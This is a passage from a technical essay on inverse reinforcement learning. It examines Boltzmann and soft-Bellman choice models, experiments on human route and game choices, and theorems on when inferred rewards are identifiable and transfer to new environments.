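Pitis solves this by treating chance and choice differently. The first two of his four axioms, which concern chance, are that utility theory applies to lotteries over fixed plans, where all randomness comes from outside the agent, and that the agent's preferences between plans stay consistent over time. These axioms give the familiar relation $Q = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V]$ for fixed plans, and Pitis assumes that it also holds when the agent will make random choices later.

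The other two axioms govern choice, and each has a part about probabilities and a part about values:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- **Monotonicity.** A better action is more likely than a worse one. Improving an action never lowers the value of the state.

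He proves that, with at least three actions and discounting, an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it follows the soft Bellman equations for some positive $\beta$.

The requirement about removing actions produces the entropy bonus. Let $f(p)$ be the value lost by removing an action that the agent chooses with probability $p$. Building up a menu by adding action 2 and then action 3 must give the same total value as adding them in the opposite order. Combined with the exponential probabilities and monotonicity, this leaves only

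$$f(p) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1-p)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and equally good roads, removing one of two roads lowers the agent's value by $\log 2 = 0.69$, and removing one of three lowers it by $\log 3 - \log 2 = 0.41$. An agent that averaged the roads' values would lose nothing in either case, even though it chose the removed road with probability 1/2 in the first and 1/3 in the second, so averaging violates the axiom.

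Pitis concludes that the choice between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations depends on "whether the agent values its own ability to choose". At the Junction, the driver would give up as much as 0.69 to toss the coin herself instead of letting a traffic officer toss it, although the odds are identical. Pitis's reason is that someone who makes her own choice can change her mind if she learns something new. That is plausible, but the value of this flexibility should depend on how much she expects to learn, whereas the axioms fix it at $\log 2$. Pitis acknowledges that the axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable" and that the requirement about removing actions is a strong assumption.

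The monotonicity axiom also rules out perfect maximisation, although Pitis calls it a minimal condition of rationality. An agent that always takes the best action violates the axiom because it gives the second-best and the worst actions the same probability, zero. Pitis proves that the agent's expected reward, without the bonus, never falls as $\beta$ rises. An agent that knows its values exactly and cares only about reward therefore gains nothing by randomising.

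The theorem is about how to design an agent. Pitis contrasts this with Luce's aim of modelling human choice, so the theorem isn't evidence that people satisfy the axioms. He says independence fails mainly when options are similar, a case Bobu and colleagues had tested on people six years earlier.

### Similar routes on a screen

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each a small grid with an obstacle between a start and a goal. A control group saw one good route to the left of the obstacle and an equally short one to the right. A test group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns. Both groups also saw a bad route through the obstacle as an attention check. Three people failed it, leaving 40 in the control group and 37 in the test group.

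The researchers used the control group's choices to measure how much people liked each side, then predicted the test group's choices. Under Boltzmann rationality, each new route on the right lowers the predicted probability of going left. The researchers' alternative, LESS, divides each route's weight by the number of routes like it, so three similar routes together count as one.

| | Left route | Right routes together |
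|---|---|---|
| Control group, observed | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Test group, Boltzmann prediction | 23% | 77% |
| Test group, LESS prediction | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Test group, observed | 41% | 59% |

The observed share is much closer to the LESS prediction. A chi-square test rejected the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). But the test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction to about 0.08, which is suggestive but not strong evidence against it. Neither model predicted that participants would favour one of the three right-hand routes over the other two.

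The nested logit, which Pitis recommends for similar options, could fit the result. It groups similar options and gives a group of $n$ equally good routes $n^m$ times the weight of a single route. Setting $m = 1$ gives Boltzmann rationality, while $m = 0$ counts the group as one option. An $m$ of about 0.24 reproduces the observed 41%, but a single percentage can't test a model with an adjustable parameter. The participants also chose from a few routes drawn on a screen, so we can't infer from their choices how people group the many possible paths through a real city.

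The assumed choice model also affects the inferred reward. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and found that inference was more accurate when the observer assumed the model that generated the data. They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent inferences across different samples of 10, 30 or 100 alternative paths. With 300 or 1,000 paths, the difference disappeared. This experiment could not measure accuracy because the participants' true preferences were unknown.

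### Habits in a kitchen

Boltzmann rationality also assumes that a person's deviations from the best choice are independent. Suppose a driver chooses each morning between two routes worth 1 and 0, with $\beta = \log 9$, so she takes the better route with probability 0.9. The probability that she takes the worse one four mornings in a row is 1 in 10,000. If she does, the model still gives the better route a probability of 0.9 on the fifth morning. But if she chose a route once with the same odds and then stuck to it, four mornings on the worse route would have a probability of 0.1, and she would certainly take it again on the fifth.

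Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative, the *Boltzmann policy distribution*, treats the person as choosing a whole policy, with probability that increases exponentially with the policy's expected reward. As the observer watches, she uses Bayes' theorem to update her beliefs about the policy. Laidlaw and Dragan tested this model on three-minute recordings (approximately) of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They used the game's objective as the known reward. The models had to predict each player's next action in three kitchen layouts.

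In all three layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of human play, even though it was given no human data beforehand. One reason is that it could learn a player's habits during the game, such as repeatedly taking the same poor action in the same situation.

The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the failure somewhat. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded those actions, Boltzmann rationality predicted better, though still worse than the policy distribution. They also set $\beta$ to 10 without fitting it to the players. Setting $\beta$ to zero amounts to random guessing, so a fitted $\beta$ could not have done worse than random guessing on the data used to fit it. A better $\beta$ still wouldn't let the model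 learn from a player's earlier actions.

### How much noise, and where it comes from

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting $\beta$ to people improves reward inference. Seven participants moved around a 10-by-10 grid in which each colour of square had a stated reward. For each of five reward functions, they gave five demonstrations and made five comparisons between pairs of paths. To make the demonstrations difficult, the game ran at six steps per second, and a player who didn't press a key in time kept sliding in the same direction.

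For each of the five reward functions, the researchers fitted $\beta$ to a participant's data from the other four, tried to infer that function, and compared the result with setting $\beta$ to 1. Fitting $\beta$ gave better inferences from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values come from 35 trials, five per person, so they may overstate how well the result would hold for other people.

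The same participants made many errors in one task and few in the other, so $\beta$ describes a person performing a particular task with particular controls. The name "rationality coefficient" is therefore misleading if it suggests a fixed trait. Lerner proposed letting $\beta$ vary from state to state, since people find some situations harder than others. But a person's choices depend on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so Lerner's method needs several people who share a reward but differ in skill. Lerner recovered the parameters in a simulated grid but did not complete the planned tests on human data.

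In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, all the candidate rewards had the same overall size, so $\beta$ could not rescale them. Under that restriction, overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a driver mistakenly takes a route worth 2 less than the best. Under her true reward, the probability of that choice is at most $e^{-2\beta}$, which is 0.14 for $\beta = 1$ but 0.00005 for $\beta = 5$. An observer who assumes $\beta = 5$ would almost rule out her true reward because of one mistake.

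Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, "it will be impossible to infer the correct reward" from behaviour alone. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too strong. They simulated demonstrators who were both short-sighted and overly influenced by intense rewards, and measured how much of the possible improvement over random behaviour an agent would lose by optimising the inferred reward. The loss was 37% with $\beta$ set to 1 and 11% with a fitted $\beta$, compared with 5% for an observer who knew the exact biases. The margins of error were about 10 percentage points.

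Fitting $\beta$ did not help with demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Their distorted odds had the same exponential form as those implied by the path-level formula of 2008. Boltzmann policies closely matched the behaviour of extremely short-sighted simulated demonstrators, with a discount factor of 0.1, but they did so about equally well under every candidate reward, so the observer could not tell which reward was true.

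## What the observer's ignorance says about the demonstrator

The simulated short-sighted demonstrators showed that a model can fit behaviour closely without identifying the reward. So when an observer fits a Boltzmann policy over soft values to a driver's trips, it matters which of three claims the observer is making. The *forecasting claim* is that the policy is a good prediction for someone who knows only certain averages. The *frequency claim* is that the driver really does choose each route as often as the policy predicts. The *reward claim* is that the multiplier measures how much she values each feature. The calculation is identical in all three cases, but the premises are not:

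| Claim | Premises that deliver it | What maximising entropy doesn't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Correct averages, known transition probabilities, log-loss as the penalty | Nothing more, for protection against the worst case |
| Frequency | Correct averages, and features that capture every regularity in her choices | Evidence that the features do this |
| Reward | Correct frequencies, a driver who weighs rewards as the soft Bellman equations describe, and a restriction that excludes equivalent rewards | Evidence about how she chooses, and grounds for the restriction |

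The 2010 paper on causal entropy contains both ends of this range, the forecasting claim and the reward claim. When introducing diagrams for their models, Ziebart and colleagues write that utilities are to be read as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions". A potential here is only a number whose exponential serves as a weight, which fits the forecasting claim. A page later, they set out to recover several interacting agents' utilities from the agents' behaviour, which requires the reward claim.

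### From a forecast to frequencies

Suppose half the drivers in a town always take route A and the other half always take route B. An observer records one trip from each of 1,000 drivers and finds 500 on each route. The maximum entropy forecast is 50% for each route, which is correct for a driver the observer hasn't seen before. The forecast is still 50% for a second trip by a driver the observer has already recorded, although she is certain to take the same route again.

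Over ten mornings with one driver, the forecaster's log-loss is 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. Someone who knew that these drivers never switch would lose 0.69 on the first morning and nothing afterwards. The worst-case guarantee still holds, because it only limits the loss to 0.69 per morning. The forecaster's caution would help if the drivers tossed a coin every morning, since a forecaster who gave 99% to a repeat of yesterday's route would then lose an average of 2.3 per morning. The average is one half in both towns, so the observer can't use it to tell which town they are in.

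Jaynes's counting argument turns the forecast into a frequency only if behaviour resembles a uniform draw from all the sequences with the right average. Only two of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices between two routes contain no switch, so under uniform draws about two of the 1,000 drivers would never switch. In this town, none of them ever does. Counting sequences can't show whether real drivers choose more at random or more by habit, which has to be learned from the drivers themselves. Laidlaw and Dragan cite support from behavioural psychology for the view that people tend to repeat their actions, and list muscle memory, consistent biases and limited computing resources among the possible causes.

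A follower of Jaynes could object that the 50% wasn't meant as a frequency. For Jaynes, a probability describes what an observer knows, and an observer who knows only the average has no reason to favour either route. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but it gives up the claim that 50% is a frequency. It also doesn't justify a 50% forecast for the second morning, because by then the observer has seen the first trip, and Jaynes's rule is to use all the available information.

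Jaynes's other reply, that a failed prediction points to a missing constraint, fits this case well. Over two mornings, the possible sequences are AA, AB, BA and BB. An observer who knows only that drivers take A half the time gives each sequence a probability of 1/4. The observer can then add a feature that equals 1 when the second choice repeats the first. If drivers repeat themselves 90% of the time, the new multiplier is log 9, about 2.20, and the forecast becomes 45% each for AA and BB and 5% each for AB and BA. If they always repeat themselves, the multiplier grows without limit and the probabilities of AB and BA go to zero.

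This repairs the forecast, but a critic can reply that the empirical content now lies in the features. Three suitable features can reproduce any distribution over the four sequences that gives each a positive probability, and 1,023 can do the same for ten mornings. With that many, the features determine the whole distribution, and the "prediction" is a copy of the data. With fewer, maximising entropy settles whatever the features leave open. Observations can therefore refute the claim that a particular list of features is sufficient, which came from the modeller's knowledge of drivers, but they cannot refute the principle of maximum entropy.

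The rejoinder doesn't make the method useless, since any statistical model depends on its choice of variables. But Jaynes's reply helps only an observer who can see the failure. The observer in this town recorded one trip per driver, and single trips would have kept confirming the 50% forecast no matter how many were recorded. The observer would have to suspect that repeat trips matter before discovering the missing constraint.

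### A habit that looks like a preference

Even correct frequencies don't establish the reward claim. Suppose a driver leaves her house and can turn left onto route A or right onto route B. The two routes are equally good to her, but out of habit she turns left on 70% of mornings. Each morning is independent of the last, so there is no hidden pattern to find. The observer fits the exponential formula:

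$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = 0.7 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_A - r_B = \log\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85$$

The forecast's log-loss is 0.61 per morning, the lowest any forecaster could achieve for these choices. But the inferred reward difference is wrong, because the true difference is zero.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of misspecification. *Statistical misspecification* means that the modeller's functions are too simple to represent the policy or the values. *Behavioural misspecification* means that the demonstrator doesn't choose in the way the model assumes. In the second case, the model still implies a reward, which the observer can estimate as precisely as the data allow, but it "need not equal the agent's structural reward". Observing more trips by the habitual driver would only make the observer more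 certain of 0.85.

If "reward" just means the number that reproduces her choices, then 0.85 is her preference for A by definition. But the number then only restates how often she makes each choice, and gives the observer no grounds for predicting what she would do elsewhere or deciding what would be good for her. The route-choice review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* states the general point, "Formal equivalence does not imply inferential equivalence." The reward and the randomness can mean different things in two methods that produce the same policy.

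### When the roads change

The wrong reward does no harm while everything stays the same. The driver could follow route A every day and be no worse off, since both routes are equally good. But the inferred reward can cause problems when somebody uses it in a new situation.

Suppose the city resurfaces route B, and this improves it by 0.5. According to the inferred reward, A is still ahead by 0.35, so a navigation app that maximises this reward sends her down A every morning. She loses 0.5 each time. The same error would occur for any improvement to B smaller than 0.85.

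Suppose instead that the city opens a third road, C, with the same features as A. The model gives A and C 41% each and B 18%. A driver who acts from habit may carry on as before without noticing C.

A change in the transitions is worse. Suppose a new one-way system swaps the two turns, so that a left turn now leads to route B and a right turn to route A. If the observer attached the reward to the roads, the model predicts that she will turn right, to follow route A, 70% of the time. But she still turns left 70% of the time out of habit, and ends up on B. The forecast's log-loss rises from 0.61 to 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 of a constant 50% forecast.

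The swap also works as an experiment. Each left turn after the change favours the habit over the preference for route A by 7 to 3, and each right turn favours the preference by the same odds. Ten mornings with seven left turns would therefore favour the habit by about 30 to 1. But they wouldn't show that it was a habit, because a driver who values a left turn at 0.85 more than a right turn would behave the same way.

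The inferred reward can also reflect the demonstrator's beliefs. Suppose a driver can take a back road, worth 0 to her, or try a motorway entrance, worth 2 when it is open and −2 when it is closed, because she then gets stuck in a queue. The police close the entrance one morning in ten, but she thinks they close it on half of all mornings. By her estimate the motorway is worth 0 on average, so she tries it half the time. An observer who assumes that she knows the true odds infers that she is indifferent between the two routes. If the radio then announces the true closure rate, she will try the motorway 83% of the time, while the observer still predicts 50%.

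*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this second kind of ambiguity. It extends earlier work on which rewards are compatible with behaviour to world models, which cover both the reward and the relations between other variables in the environment. Behaviour only partly determines the world model, so the observer can predict only a set of possible actions after the environment changes.

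### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this ambiguity extends when the observer assumes nothing about the demonstrator's rationality. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and habits. The observer has to infer both the reward and the planner from the resulting policy alone.

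Their first theorem is that any reward fits any policy. The proof takes a line: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Suppose a driver takes route A every day. Three simple explanations fit her perfectly:

- She picks whatever has the highest immediate reward, and A is worth 1 while everything else is worth 0.
- She picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward, and A is worth −1 while everything else is worth 0.
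- She takes A whatever the rewards are, and every route is worth 0.

City officials who wanted to please her would keep A open under the first explanation and close it under the second. They wouldn't need to do anything under the third.

Amin and Singh found that watching an optimal demonstrator in several environments removes most of the ambiguity. But adding environments cannot distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone who minimises its negative, because both make the same choices in every environment.

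Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably find the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy. The three explanations above contain hardly anything else, so they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic explanation needs more information, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity doesn't separate a realistic reward from its negative either, because reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds only a few instructions.

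Armstrong and Mindermann prove the existence theorem and the sign reversal, although they acknowledge that the second proof depends on a programming language in which such operations are short. They conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are much longer than degenerate ones. They support this conjecture with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what counts as rational.

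The observer's ignorance can lead to large losses. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards, applied here, implies that whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under the worst reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that the observer can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. They point out that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions.

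In maximum entropy IRL, the reward claim depends on the assumption that the driver plans with the soft Bellman equations. This is a strong normative assumption. It excludes all three explanations above, because a soft policy gives every route a positive probability and better routes a higher one. The maximum entropy derivation can't justify the assumption, because it selects a distribution for the observer and doesn't model how the driver plans. The justification has to come from the derivations that start with the chooser, or from experiments on people.

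### Small mistakes in the planner

No planner will describe a person exactly, so it matters how much an approximate one distorts the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied when an observer with unlimited data would infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly. If the observer assumes the soft Bellman model, a correct ranking is guaranteed only if the demonstrator follows a soft policy for her true reward, though her rationality coefficient may differ from the one the observer assumed.

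Assuming a Boltzmann policy over *optimal* values places equally strict requirements on the demonstrator if the observer wants the full ranking, but weaker ones if the observer only wants to know which policies are optimal. As long as the demonstrator sometimes takes every action in each state, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies exactly when her most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. A driver who takes the better of two routes 51% of the time meets this condition, but the driver with the 70% habit doesn't, because both of her routes are optimal and she takes one more often.

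Confusing the two kinds of Boltzmann policy can itself reverse a conclusion. Recall the district with ten roads worth 0, which the driver entered 57.5% of the time although the alternative road was worth 2. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy over optimal values reads those frequencies as

$$Q^*(\text{district}) - Q^*(\text{road}) = \log\frac{10}{e^2} \approx 0.30$$

and concludes that the district is better. In fact every road through it is worse by 2.

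*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Two unrelated rewards, at right angles to each other, are 0.71 apart. Even a tiny error in the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities rules out any guarantee that the distance is below 0.5. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that slight errors in either would give a reward with similar optimal policies, and left the question to later work.

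The discount factor matters so much because reward changes that cancel under one discount factor may not cancel under another. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and considers giving some state a potential of 1,000, which adds 900 to the reward for entering the state and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. The later loss is discounted to 900, so the two changes cancel, the policy stays the same, and the observer can't tell whether the reward includes them. If the driver's discount factor is really 0.91, the loss is discounted to 910, and the changes lower her return from entering the state by 10. This hidden difference grows in proportion to the potential.

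Transition probabilities work in a similar way when the reward depends on what happens after an action. Suppose the observer believes that police close the motorway entrance one morning in ten. Adding 10 to the reward for finding it open and subtracting 90 for finding it closed changes the average reward by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. If the true rate is one in twenty, the same change raises the average by 5. An observer who is right about today's closure rate therefore can't distinguish two rewards whose averages will differ as soon as the police change how often they close the entrance. This also explains why Skalse and Abate could not guarantee transfer to new transitions even with a correct planner.

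Their third negative result concerns small errors in the observed policy, such as those from a limited sample. For any planner that responds continuously to the reward, including both kinds of Boltzmann policy, very different rewards can lead to nearly identical policies. A driver takes A 50.025% of the time if it is better than B by 0.001, and 49.975% of the time if it is worse by the same amount. An observer would need about four million mornings to shrink the standard error to half the gap between those two rates.

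This last result is less serious than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores the size of rewards. The two rewards rank the routes in opposite order, so their distance is 1, but a driver who followed the wrong one would lose only 0.001 per trip. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that weaker measures might permit weaker guarantees.

The other two results also describe what can happen, not what usually happens. They depend on the observer allowing rewards with huge hidden potentials or offsetting terms. If the reward depends only on miles of motorway, it can contain neither, and a slightly wrong discount factor produces a slightly wrong multiplier. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward may avoid their negative results, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction, which depends on the features the modeller chooses.

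Some evidence on typical errors is more encouraging than the theorems. In a longer treatment, Skalse and Abate cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who tested IRL with several planners taken from behavioural psychology. A wrong planner could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a less wrong one reduced them. This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that a better rationality coefficient helps. Learning the planner from data is harder. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

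### When an inferred reward transfers

Results from 2026, all of which assume a planner, give conditions under which the reward claim, or something close to it, holds in a new environment.

An observer who sees only one environment can't determine the potential for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, well before IRL researchers proved it in their own terms. Seeing several environments can help an observer who knows the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent (roughly, no environment is a blend of the others), the reward transfers even when the observer hasn't fully identified it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that more environments don't necessarily help an observer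 who doesn't know the planner.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about her own objective. It assumes that her behaviour in every environment is the soft policy for some reward close to the true one. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator would perform, apart from error due to limited data. The assumption also covers a demonstrator who is either more or less random than the observer supposes, because the difference in randomness only rescales the reward.

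This result is reassuring about small mistakes, but its condition must hold in every environment. The driver with the 70% habit follows a soft policy for a reward that favours A by 0.85 on the original roads, and for one that favours B by 0.85 after the one-way system swaps the turns. If the reward is attached to the roads, no single reward explains both policies, so the guarantee doesn't cover her. An observer who has seen only one environment can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

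Gleave and Toyer mention that the observer could also ask the demonstrator to compare outcomes directly. Her answers can settle differences that her demonstrations leave open, including differences in states she never visits, but this takes more effort from her. Asking the driver whether she would mind losing route A would distinguish a habit from a preference more directly than observing another year of trips, though the observer still has to assume that her answer reflects what she wants.

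### What holds without any psychology

None of these objections affects the guarantees of equal expected reward (for linear rewards) and smallest worst-case log-loss. The proofs don't assume anything about why the demonstrator behaves as she does, so the guarantees hold whether a driver is following a preference, a habit or her employer's rota.

That is enough for many purposes. A traffic department forecasting how many cars will cross a bridge next Tuesday needs the forecasting claim, and perhaps the frequency claim, but it doesn't need to know what the drivers enjoy. Skalse and Abate likewise separate *imitation learning*, which copies behaviour, from *preference elicitation*, which tries to find out what someone wants. A false inferred reward can be good enough for imitation if it helps the imitator, and they aim their criticism at preference elicitation. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar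 (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, observe that most work in the field treats the inferred utility as "a mathematical intermediary" for mimicking the demonstrator. They prefer to call fitted parameters a *projection* of behaviour onto a family of models that the modeller has chosen. On that description, 0.85 correctly summarises the habitual driver within the family of soft policies, without implying anything about what she wants.

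However, the defence covers only the fitted policy in the environment where the averages came from. It doesn't cover a machine that maximises the inferred reward. The driver who dislikes motorways averages 1.2 miles a day on them out of habit, but such a machine would send the driver down the full motorway every morning.
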